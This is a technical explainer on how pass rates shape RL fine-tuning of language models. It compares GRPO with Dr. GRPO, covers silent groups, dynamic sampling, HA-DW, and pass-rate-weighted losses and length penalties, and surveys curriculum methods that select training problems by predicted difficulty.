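Both objectives are highest when the model always solves every problem, but they give different weight to gains in pass rate. Raising a pass rate by five percentage points always adds 0.05 to Dr. GRPO's objective. The same increase adds 0.10 to GRPO's objective if the pass rate goes from 50% to 55%, and 0.19 if it goes from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95%.

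This also explains how GRPO can give more weight to progress on a hard problem and still make a smaller update. GRPO weights each unit of progress by 4.6 at p = 0.05 and by 2 at p = 0.5. But the pass rate is much less responsive at p = 0.05, where p(1 − p) is 0.0475, than at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Multiplying weight by responsiveness gives 0.22 at p = 0.05 and 0.50 at p = 0.5.

It isn't clear which objective produces the better model. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, trained Qwen3-8B with and without the division on four science subjects and a tool-use task. Average accuracy was 65.8% with the division and 64.6% without it. The division raised accuracy in chemistry, biology and tool use but lowered it by about four points each in physics and materials science.

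### How common are silent groups?

If the rollouts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A group is silent in either case, so

chance of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts, the chance that all pass or all fail is 0.8% at a pass rate of p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 66% at p = 0.05. At p = 0.05, the chance falls to 44% with 16 rollouts and 4% with 64.

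Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on each, measured from 64 rollouts.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They checked the formula by drawing smaller groups from the recorded rollouts, which gave 43% for groups of eight. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either 0 or 64 times out of 64, and they describe these problems as silent at every group size. That claim is too strong, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

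Silent groups can make up most of a training run. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with eight rollouts per problem, and in about 70% of the steps every rollout failed and the model learned nothing. The run looked so unproductive that Verma drafted an order to stop it before noticing that the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48.

Bay and Yearick also used Big-Math to estimate how much dividing by σ shifts training towards problems with very low or very high pass rates. They added up the multipliers for all the problems and calculated the share from problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. For very large groups, that share is 13.9% under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. The share from problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 is 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

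With groups of eight, the shift is much smaller because hard problems mostly produce silent groups, which GRPO cannot scale up. Bay and Yearick measured 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO in a simulation that started from the Big-Math pass rates. At p = 0.05, GRPO's average multiplier, counting silent groups as zero, is 0.12 with eight rollouts and 0.22 in very large groups. Getting within 5% of the large-group value takes 11 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. The difficulty bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified is real, but the 24.7% figure overstates it for the group sizes that developers normally use.

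In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99 in 150 steps, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Since σ² is smaller than σ, Dr. GRPO also takes smaller steps at the same learning rate, which could explain part of the gap. The simulated policy had a separate parameter for each of its 6,000 problems, so, unlike in a language model, practice on one problem could not help with another.

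### Discarding silent groups

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that replaces silent groups through *dynamic sampling*. At each step, the system samples 16 rollouts per problem, discards the silent groups, and draws new problems until mixed groups fill the batch. Without dynamic sampling, the number of mixed groups per batch kept shrinking during training because the model solved more and more problems on every rollout.

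Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the system's changes. The developers added the changes one after another, so the gain measures its effect when combined with the others rather than on its own. The competition also has only 30 problems.

Dynamic sampling makes the average update larger without changing its direction, because groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail contribute nothing to the update, and their replacements come from the same pool of problems. It also makes the update less noisy, because every batch has the same number of mixed groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the method biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, since hard problems seldom produce a mixed group and dynamic sampling discards most of their groups. However, plain GRPO has the same bias,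 because it keeps those groups but gets no gradient from them. The remedy in *Reinforce-Ada* does address the cause, because it varies the number of rollouts by problem instead of using one group size.

The main drawback is that the model has to generate more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, gives the increase as up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Some of these formed usable groups but arrived after the batch was full, so the developers began saving them for the next batch. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because the time per step depends mostly on the few longest responses. It also reports that the model reached the same performance sooner with the extra sampling.

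One comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), found no benefit from dynamic sampling. With groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the runs with dynamic sampling did worse than those without it. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave only the wrong ones. DAPO's rule discards whole groups, so it can't do this, and the result may reflect a different implementation.

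### Do rare correct answers get too little credit?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the groups left after discarding give biased estimates of difficulty. They mainly analyse advantages that are not divided by σ, so a correct rollout gets 1 minus the group average instead of the ideal 1 − p.

Over all groups, including the silent ones, the group average is an unbiased estimate of p. This stops being true once the silent groups are gone. On a hard problem, nearly all the silent groups are complete failures, so the mixed groups are the ones in which the model did unusually well. The expected average in a mixed group is

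(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G).

The expected pass rate in a mixed group, one with both correct and wrong rollouts, is the overall average minus the part that comes from all-correct groups, divided by the chance of a mixed group. For a true pass rate of p = 0.05 and a group size of G = 8, this is 0.05/0.337, or about 0.15, which is three times the true rate. A correct rollout in such a group therefore gets an average credit of 0.83 instead of 0.95. On easy problems the error is reversed, and wrong rollouts get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard problems and exploits easy ones too much.

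An update that compares each rollout's score with its group's average points, on average, in the right direction for raising plain accuracy. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) includes a proof that, averaged over all groups of G rollouts, this update equals (G − 1)/G times the true gradient of the expected reward. The factor is 7/8 for groups of eight, whether the problem is easy or hard, and a slightly higher learning rate would cancel it. It arises because the group average includes the rollout's own score. Comparing each rollout only with the others removes the factor.

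For the problem with p = 0.05, only 34% of groups are mixed, and these supply all of that average, so a mixed group's update is about 2.6 times the true gradient. Each correct rollout gets slightly too little credit (0.83 instead of 0.95), but the update is still too large because mixed groups contain more correct rollouts than usual and penalise each wrong one by 0.145 instead of 0.05. Nearly all of the shortfall in credit comes from including the rollout's own score in the group average, since 0.83 is almost exactly 7/8 of 0.95. The proportion is about the same at p = 0.5.

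This seems to contradict Liu, Chen and colleagues, who say that GRPO gives very hard problems too much weight. A group with one correct rollout out of eight, on a problem with p = 0.05, shows how both claims can hold:

| | Credit for the correct rollout | Credit if p were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Without division by σ (Dr. GRPO) | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| With division by σ (GRPO) | 2.65 | 4.36 |

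Liu, Chen and colleagues compare the two rows and object that dividing by σ triples the weight of this group but only doubles the weight of an evenly split one. Yang and colleagues compare the two columns and find the credit too low in both rows. They also prove that dividing by σ does not remove this error, because σ comes from the same mixed group.

### HA-DW

Yang and colleagues' correction is called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, or HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate C of the share of rollouts that the model gets right across recent batches, and gives recent results more influence when that share is changing quickly. A problem counts as hard if its measured pass rate is below C. HA-DW then multiplies each advantage by

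λ × exp(±|k/G − C|),

where λ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct rollouts on hard problems and wrong rollouts on easy ones, and negative for the rest.

Suppose C is 0.5 and one rollout in eight is correct. The pass rate is then 0.375 below C, so HA-DW multiplies the correct rollout's advantage by 1.45λ and the wrong rollouts' advantages by 0.69λ. HA-DW has no effect on silent groups.

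The measured gains are modest but fairly consistent. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on 7,500 problems from MATH.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW | DAPO | DAPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 28.1 |

For the 4B model trained with GRPO, almost all of the gain on MATH test problems came from the two hardest levels, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Most of the benefit remained without the running estimate C. With a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 instead, the same model averaged 47.8% to 48.1%, less than a point below its average with C.

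Giving more weight to rare successes helped in these runs, but the results don't show that it helped by removing a statistical error, since the average update already pointed in the right direction for plain accuracy. HA-DW may instead work by shifting effort towards hard problems, as GRPO's division by σ does. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes a similar change to DAPO that amplifies the advantages of correct rollouts on the hard problems that dynamic sampling keeps.

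All such methods carry the risk that a rare success may be a lucky guess. Where guessing is easy, a large share of the lone correct rollouts on hard problems will be guesses, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* points out that GRPO already gives these its largest advantages. The cap on step size offers little protection because it limits how far a rollout's probability can move, not the size of the advantage. HA-DW would give these guesses even more weight.

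### Weighting a loss by pass rate

Some training methods have no built-in link to difficulty, and their designers add the pass rate explicitly. In one such method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The model first attempts a problem. The copy then receives feedback, such as a correct solution, and assigns a probability to each token of the attempt. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards the copy's predictions. SDPO therefore gives guidance on every token, whereas GRPO applies one advantage to a whole rollout, but SDPO treats all problems alike regardless of pass rate.

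Liu, Cao and colleagues multiplied SDPO's loss on each problem by

√(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ = k/G.

Each problem's weight was the σ from GRPO's update, so a problem with one success in eight got a weight of 0.33 and an evenly split one got 0.50. The weights were then divided by their average over the mixed groups in the batch, so that the overall step size would not shrink as the model mastered more problems.

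On the same science and tool-use tasks as before, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

| Weight on each problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain SDPO) | 71.6% |
| √(p̂(1 − p̂)), updated at every step | 74.8% |
| p̂(1 − p̂), updated at every step | 71.3% |
| p̂(1 − p̂), measured once before training | 68.2% |
| 1 if p̂ is between 0.2 and 0.8, otherwise 0 | 70.7% |

Only the square-root weight beat using no weight. With that weight, a second model, OLMo-3-7B, improved from 68.3% to 70.1%. Weights measured once before training did worst, probably in part because they went out of date. That version also normalised its weights differently, however. The largest gains on Qwen3-8B were in physics and biology, which had only 80 and 50 test questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

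The weighting also has a drawback in SDPO that doesn't arise in GRPO. When every rollout in a group fails, SDPO may still have useful feedback, such as an error message from a program, but the group's pass-rate weight is zero, so that feedback has no effect on the update.

### Length penalties that depend on the pass rate

Pass rates can also enter the reward. Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs, so developers subtract a penalty for long responses from the reward. A fixed penalty can discourage the long reasoning that hard problems require. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model at ServiceNow and multiplied the penalty on each correct rollout by the group's measured pass rate, so that harder problems carried a smaller penalty.

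The penalty applies only near the maximum length, where it rises steadily from 0 to 1. A correct response halfway through this zone would normally lose half a point. If it is the only correct one out of eight, it loses 0.06 and keeps a reward of 0.94. If seven of the eight are correct, it loses 0.44 and keeps 0.56. Wrong responses always get the full penalty, as do responses cut off at the limit, so the model gains nothing by using up its budget without finishing.

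Pardinas and colleagues compared this with a fixed penalty, keeping the base model, data and training method the same:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, fixed penalty | Accuracy, pass-rate penalty | Extra tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7% | 78.3% | 2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.7% | 70.8% | 6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.9% | 69.8% | about 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.6% | 77.3% | about 28% |

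AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain of 6.6 points there amounts to about two problems. On the AIME problems on which the fixed-penalty model did worst, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and responses became longer, as intended, but selecting problems this way tends to make the other model look better. Correct responses on the easiest problems became 6% shorter, which was also intended.

A length penalty also changes which groups produce no update. If all eight rollouts are correct but some are long enough to be penalized, their rewards differ, and the group produces an update that trains the model only to be shorter. GRPO's division by σ can make this update large even when the differences in length are small, because it rescales any spread in the rewards to the same size. The pass-rate factor doesn't reduce the update, since it is 1 when every rollout is correct.

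*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) describes another reward that combines the measured pass rate with response length, and notes that the resulting update isn't the gradient of any fixed expected reward. As the model improves, the same correct answer at the same length can earn a different reward.

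## How are pass rates used to choose and order problems?

Developers also use pass rates to decide which problems the model should attempt, so that fewer rollouts end up in silent groups. Their methods differ mainly in when they measure pass rates. A pass rate measured once, before training, goes out of date as the model improves. Measuring at every step avoids this but wastes rollouts on problems the system then discards. Newer methods try to avoid both drawbacks by predicting pass rates from earlier results.

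### Once, before training

In the simplest method, the model attempts every candidate problem several times, and the developer keeps the problems with pass rates inside a fixed band. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses pass rates to remove problems that are too easy or too hard, then ranks the rest by how uncertain the model is about them. If the problems have no answer keys, it ranks all of them by uncertainty and uses a small sample labeled by people to set the cut-offs.

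Measuring pass rates for a large collection can take more rollouts than the training that follows. Washbourne and colleagues began reinforcement learning on their model ZAYA1-8B with 84,604 problems whose earlier pass rates were at most 0.75, and mostly much lower. Measuring that many problems at 16 rollouts each would take about 1.35 million rollouts. That is about the number used in 660 of their training steps, and this first stage lasted only 232 steps. However, developers can reuse the measurements across several training runs, and some public collections, such as Big-Math, come with a model's pass rates.

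Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested a fixed filter that kept problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which they had first fine-tuned on 1,100 worked solutions. When they measured pass rates with the fine-tuned model itself, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 26.3%, the same as without a filter. When they measured pass rates with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy was 28.4%. When they also sorted the problems by difficulty, the averages were 26.7% and 27.8%, respectively.

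The larger model's pass rates worked better than the small model's own, possibly because the larger model's ability lay between that of the small model before and after training. Its pass rates may therefore have suited the middle of the run better. The difference could also be chance, since a single question on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, moves the average by 0.7 points.

### Between stages

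Developers who train in stages can measure pass rates again before each stage. Between the main stages of ZAYA1-8B's training, Washbourne and colleagues ran the current model on their data and removed the problems with the highest pass rates, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. The model answered first in its instruction mode, then in its thinking mode with settings closer to those used in training. Presumably the instruction mode came first because it takes less compute and can identify problems that don't need long reasoning.

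The second pass used a shorter response limit than training, which saves computation but makes some problems look harder than they are. This error is safer for a filter that removes only easy problems, because it keeps some easy problems rather than discarding useful ones.

Reinforcement learning as a whole raised ZAYA1-8B's score on AIME 2026 from 68.3% to 89.1%. Washbourne and colleagues did not test the refiltering separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

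*CurES* (2025) describes a more regular version, which divides training into rounds with a fixed number of steps and re-estimates the pass rates in each round. The estimates determine which problems the model attempts and how many rollouts each one gets.

### At every step

Bae and colleagues' main method, online difficulty filtering, measures pass rates while it builds each batch:

1. Sort the problems by how often the model has attempted them, and start with the least attempted.
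2. Generate 16 rollouts for the next problem with the current policy and calculate the measured pass rate.
3. If the pass rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, add the problem and its rollouts to the batch. Otherwise, discard the rollouts.
4. Continue until the batch contains 16 problems, then calculate GRPO's advantages and update the model.

The system works on many problems in parallel, so a slow one does not hold up the rest. The model trains on the same rollouts used to measure an accepted problem's pass rate, so the only extra rollouts are those for rejected problems. DAPO's dynamic sampling works the same way, but accepts any problem whose rollouts include at least one success and one failure.

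The table shows results for the 3B model with bands of different widths. The last two columns, calculated from the binomial distribution, give the chance that a group of 16 rollouts passes the filter.

| Pass rates accepted | Correct rollouts out of 16 | Average accuracy | Chance of acceptance if p = 0.5 | Chance of acceptance if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 0 to 16 | 26.3% | 100% | 100% |
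| Above 0 and below 1 | 1 to 15 | 27.3% | over 99% | 81% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 to 14 | 28.4% | over 99% | 49% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4 to 12 | 29.8% | 98% | 7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 5 to 11 | 30.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7 to 9 | 29.9% | 55% | under 0.1% |

The results for the three narrowest pass-rate bands are too close to rank. With a 7B model, choosing problems with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 41.8%.

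Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones did worse than no filter, with averages between 23.8% and 25.9%. Removing only the problems the model always failed gave 24.9%, and removing only those it always solved gave 24.2%, yet removing both gave 27.3%. These results are hard to explain because GRPO learns little or nothing from either kind of problem. Differences of a point or two in these experiments are therefore probably often noise.

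With filtering to the narrowest band, the model also passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates. Bae and colleagues found that filtering could also reduce wall-clock time, but that the narrowest band needed many more rollouts to fill a batch and could make training take longer. One reason is that a band from 0.4 to 0.6 rejects 45% of groups even when the true pass rate is exactly 0.5, as the table shows.

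The filter selected harder problems as the model improved. Throughout training, the model failed about half its attempts on the selected problems. When the researchers tested the starting model and the final model on the same batches, both had lower pass rates on the later batches than on the earlier ones.

### Spending fewer rollouts on rejected problems

*SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the compute spent on rejected problems by generating each group of rollouts in two stages. The model first makes roughly four to eight attempts at a problem and completes the group only if the results suggest a suitable difficulty. Full groups typically have 16 to 64 rollouts, according to the paper, so rejecting a problem early can save most of the compute it would have used.

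How much this saves depends on the problems. Suppose a full group has 16 rollouts, and a problem qualifies for the remaining 12 if its first four are mixed, meaning they include both a success and a failure. By Bay and Yearick's estimates for Big-Math, 41 out of 100 problems would qualify, and the process would take 892 rollouts, or 22 per qualifying problem. Generating all 16 rollouts for every problem would take 1,600 and produce 68 mixed groups, or 24 rollouts per mixed group. The saving is small because the four-rollout test also rejects 27 problems that would have produced a mixed group. It would be much larger if the model had fully mastered most problems in the collection or had almost no chance of solving them.

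Another option is to reuse problems that recently had a suitable pass rate. *Prompt replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores each problem whose latest pass rate was between 0.25 and 0.75, and prioritizes those closest to 0.5. A stored problem must wait 10 steps before it is reused, and can be reused at most 15 times. Up to three-quarters of each batch comes from the store and the rest from the full collection. The model writes new rollouts each time, and the problem returns to the store only if its new pass rate is still in that range.

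The method requires no extra rollouts, because every measurement comes from ordinary training. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, it produced fewer groups in which every rollout failed, and accuracy initially rose faster than in plain training. Accuracy later levelled off and plain training caught up, so there was no gain in final accuracy. Baroian and Berger attribute the plateau to settings that reused problems too aggressively. They also warn against testing such methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, a model family whose accuracy improves easily, because their results on it did not carry over to other models.

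### Predicting pass rates from past attempts

A system that can predict pass rates can reject problems without generating rollouts for them. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) introduces Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), which keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each problem's pass rate. Methods of this kind repeat four steps, shown here with invented figures and a simple statistical model.

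Before the model has attempted a problem, the system treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If two of the first eight rollouts are correct, the updated distribution over pass rates has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

The system draws one random value from each problem's distribution, for example 0.41 for this problem. This takes almost no computation because it doesn't use the language model.

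*Choice.* The problems whose random values are closest to 0.5 form the next batch.

*Update.* The model attempts the chosen problems as part of normal training, and the system adds the results to its records. If five of eight new rollouts are correct, the total is 7 out of 16 and the centre moves to 0.44. The system may discount the older attempts because they came from a weaker policy. Counting them at half weight moves the centre to 0.50 instead.

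This approach is called *Thompson sampling*. It draws a pass rate at random from the distribution instead of always using the centre, so problems with uncertain pass rates can still be chosen. For a problem the model has never attempted, the draw has a 20% chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.6. After eight failures, that chance drops to 1%, so the system may not return to the problem for a long time, even if the model has since learned to solve it. Counting the old failures at half weight raises the chance to 7%.

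*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) discounts older evidence more heavily when a new result is further from the prediction. The system predicts the variance of a problem's rewards instead of its pass rate. If a new result is s standard deviations from the prediction, the system multiplies the weight of the older evidence by exp(−s²), which reduces it to 37% at one standard deviation and 2% at two. Uncertainty about a problem also grows while the problem goes unused, so the system eventually tries it again.

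One study compared several ways of choosing problems, using two Qwen3 models and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Thompson sampling produced roughly 40% more mixed groups (those with both correct and incorrect answers) than random selection, and training took about as long. Dynamic sampling keeps only mixed groups, but training took much longer. Accuracy on the training problems rose faster with dynamic sampling than with random selection, and Thompson sampling achieved much of the same gain. The benefit was mainly in speed, as no method was consistently best on separate benchmarks.

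The comparison included a version that arranges problems in a tree by how similar the model's internal representations of them are. The system chooses a branch by the same kind of random draw, then a smaller branch within it, and so on down to a single problem. The result on that problem also changes the estimates for the branches it belongs to. This method gave rarer types of problem more training. McKenzie and colleagues report strong results on GPQA, a science benchmark, but weaker ones on several mathematics benchmarks.

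*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) replaces MoPPS's update with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter assumes that the pass rate drifts between measurements, so the estimate for a problem becomes less certain the longer the model goes without attempting it. The filter's predictions were closer than MoPPS's to the measured pass rates throughout training.

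### Learning to predict difficulty

Keeping a separate pass-rate estimate for each problem works poorly in a large collection, where the policy may attempt most problems only once or twice. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) instead uses one small model, trained on the results from all problems, to estimate pass rates for problems the policy has rarely or never attempted. Training was up to twice as fast as with random selection, and performance also improved. The small model can also help decide how much computation the trained policy should spend on each question.

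Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, train a *value model* alongside the policy to predict how likely the current policy is to solve a given problem. The system then picks problems predicted to be of intermediate difficulty. Training and running the value model adds computation, but running it once on a problem takes far less compute than generating several long solutions.

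On the mathematics collections MATH and DeepScaleR, the method found problems of intermediate difficulty 12.1 and 16.9 times faster than filtering by rollouts. Overall training speeds up by much less, because the policy must still generate rollouts for the selected problems. Gao and colleagues report that their method either reached the highest accuracy or needed much less time to match other methods. In the same experiments, they found that the best batch size is a compromise, because larger batches give more accurate updates but take longer to generate.

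*HeaPA* (2026), which uses the policy itself to estimate difficulty, includes a similar method as a baseline. Trained on DAPO's mathematics problems, the baseline reached a final accuracy of 50.3%, clearly above plain GRPO and level with Reinforce-Ada, which varies the number of rollouts by problem. The paper argues that adding new problems during training improves results further.

### Choosing categories of problems

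A simpler way to share evidence across problems is to estimate the value of whole categories. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of category as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each category is a machine, or "arm", and its payout is the average absolute value of the advantages that its problems produce.

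Each category c has a score Q(c), which starts at zero. To fill a batch, the system repeatedly picks a category with probability proportional to exp(Q(c)/τ), then picks a problem from it at random. A small τ concentrates training on the categories with the highest scores, while a large τ spreads it more evenly. After the update, the system calculates the mean absolute advantage r(c) for each category in the batch and changes the score to

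new Q(c) = α × r(c) + (1 − α) × old Q(c).

The constant α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. Since GRPO calculates the advantages anyway, the method needs no extra rollouts.

For a problem with pass rate p, GRPO's mean absolute advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.6 at p = 0.1. The method therefore favours categories with many problems of medium difficulty. Averaging advantages is also more informative than averaging pass rates. If a model always solves half the problems in a category and never solves the rest, the category's average pass rate is 0.5, but its mean absolute advantage is zero.

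Chen, Lu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on three kinds of puzzle, each in a separate run, and on mathematics problems from MATH. The puzzles were Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target; Zebra logic puzzles; and ARC-1D, which requires inferring a rule from examples. For each puzzle, they trained on the three easiest levels and tested on a harder one. The categories were the difficulty levels that the puzzle generators or the dataset already defined.

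| Test | 3B, random order | 3B, easy to hard | 3B, Self-Evolving Curriculum | 7B, random order | 7B, easy to hard | 7B, Self-Evolving Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hardest level | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra, hardest level | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D, hardest level | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
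| MATH500 | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 48.6% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

These gains are in accuracy, measured at each run's best checkpoint, and are clearest for the smaller model on the hardest puzzles. The larger model did slightly worse on three of the six tests than it did with random order. Chen, Lu and colleagues report a 33% relative gain for the 3B model on AIME, which amounts to less than one extra problem out of 30.

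In another experiment, they trained the 3B model on all three puzzles together, with nine categories, one for each combination of puzzle and level. With Self-Evolving Curriculum, accuracy on the hardest level was 31.2% for Zebra and 32.7% for ARC-1D, compared with 25.4% and 25.1% with random selection. On Countdown, it was only one point higher, but the model trained with random selection lost much of its Countdown ability partway through the run, which did not happen with Self-Evolving Curriculum.

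The method depends on having sensible categories in advance, and its developers had to tune both α and τ. *DUMP* describes a similar method that also scores groups of problems by the size of their advantages, but adjusts how often it samples each group using an upper-confidence-bound rule, which favours groups it has sampled less often.

When a program generates the problems, a curriculum can change their difficulty directly. In its second stage, ZAYA1-8B trained on 400 problem generators, each with a numerical difficulty setting. The scheduler raised the setting by one if more than 70% of a group's 16 rollouts were correct, and lowered it by one if none were. By the binomial distribution, a setting with a pass rate of 0.5 would rise after about 4% of groups, and one with a pass rate of 0.2 would fall after about 3%. The setting therefore changes quickly only when the pass rate is high or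 close to zero.

Washbourne and colleagues chose the starting settings by Thompson sampling. For each generator, they kept a set of possible curves relating difficulty to pass rate. They drew one curve, tested the model at the difficulty where that curve predicted a pass rate of about 0.5, and gave more weight to the curves that fitted the result. They had to search because the generators' difficulty scales were not comparable. The model could solve problems from some generators at settings above 100 but rarely solved problems from others even at zero. These tests required extra rollouts, whereas the later adjustments used the results of ordinary training.

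### Estimating improvement instead

A pass rate near 0.5 suggests that a problem is useful, but it doesn't measure how much the model learns from the problem. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) trains a second neural network, the curator, to choose problems on which the policy will improve. After each update, the system measures how much the policy's probability of producing each rollout it just trained on has changed. It multiplies these changes by the rollouts' advantages to estimate the improvement on each problem.

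Take the digit-sum problem, with two correct rollouts out of eight and advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 before division by σ. If the update makes each correct rollout 10% more probable and each wrong one 5% less probable, the estimated improvement is

(2 × 0.75 × 1.10 − 6 × 0.25 × 0.95) / 8 = 0.028,

or about three percentage points. The calculation requires the updated model to process the old rollouts once more, which is much cheaper than generating new ones. The curator then learns to give a higher probability to problems with large estimated improvements. A problem gets credit only for the improvement on itself, however, and not for any help that practising it gives with other problems.

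Gu and colleagues report that their method reached the same performance up to 80% faster. It also scored higher than the strongest alternative they tested, by a relative 28.6% on AIME 2024 and 30.5% on ARC-1D.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it measures | How often | Extra rollouts | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band, as tested by Bae and colleagues | Pass rate of the starting model or another model | Once | One pass over all the problems | Final accuracy: 0 to 2.1 points |
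| Refiltering in ZAYA1-8B | Current model's pass rate | Between stages | Two passes over the data each time | Not tested separately |
| Online difficulty filtering | Current model's pass rate | Every step | All rollouts for rejected problems | Both: 3.5 points for the 3B model with the 0.2–0.8 band, and fewer updates |
| Prompt replay | Pass rate in the latest group | Whenever the model attempts a problem | None | Early speed only |
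| Thompson sampling, as tested by McKenzie and colleagues | Predicted variance of the rewards | Updated after each attempt | None | Mainly speed; mixed results on benchmarks |
| Small shared predictive model | Predicted pass rate | Every step | None | Both: up to twice as fast, with better performance |
| Prompt Curriculum Learning | Value model's predicted pass rate | Every step | None, but the value model needs training | Higher accuracy or less time |
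| Self-Evolving Curriculum | Mean absolute advantage of each category | Every step | None | Final accuracy, mostly for the smaller model |
| Actor-Curator | Estimated improvement on each problem | Every step | None, but the model reprocesses old rollouts | Both: up to 80% faster, with higher accuracy |

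## Do problems solved about half the time teach the most?

Most of the selection methods above favour problems with pass rates near 0.5. The usual argument is that silent groups waste computation, and that problems of middling difficulty speed up training and produce a better final model. The first claim follows from GRPO's arithmetic. Several experiments show faster training, at least when speed is measured in updates rather than rollouts. The evidence for a better final model is mixed, with gains of a few points in some studies and no clear gain in others.

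### Why theory points to the middle

A right-or-wrong reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It differs from its average by 1 − p when the model succeeds and by p when it fails, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A problem's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on that problem. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.2 and 0.09 at p = 0.1.

The size of GRPO's advantages leads to a similar curve. In a large group, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). Ignoring the signs, the average advantage, which Self-Evolving Curriculum uses to score categories, is

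p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

This is 1 at p = 0.5 and still 0.8 at p = 0.2 or p = 0.8. The curve is flat enough that the exact edges of a difficulty band shouldn't matter much.

The average *squared* advantage, however, is 1 at every pass rate between 0 and 1. So whether GRPO's advantages are largest at a pass rate of one half depends on how one averages them.

### The bound in LILO

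Foster and colleagues give the best-known argument that learnability limits improvement. Let J be the model's expected reward on a problem. If the learning rate η is small, a step along the gradient of J raises J by about η times the gradient's squared length. Their theorem limits that length:

‖gradient of J‖² ≤ (average of ‖g‖²) × p(1 − p),

where g is the gradient of a single rollout, the direction that makes the rollout more likely. If p is close to 0 or 1, the right-hand side is small, and so is any possible improvement.

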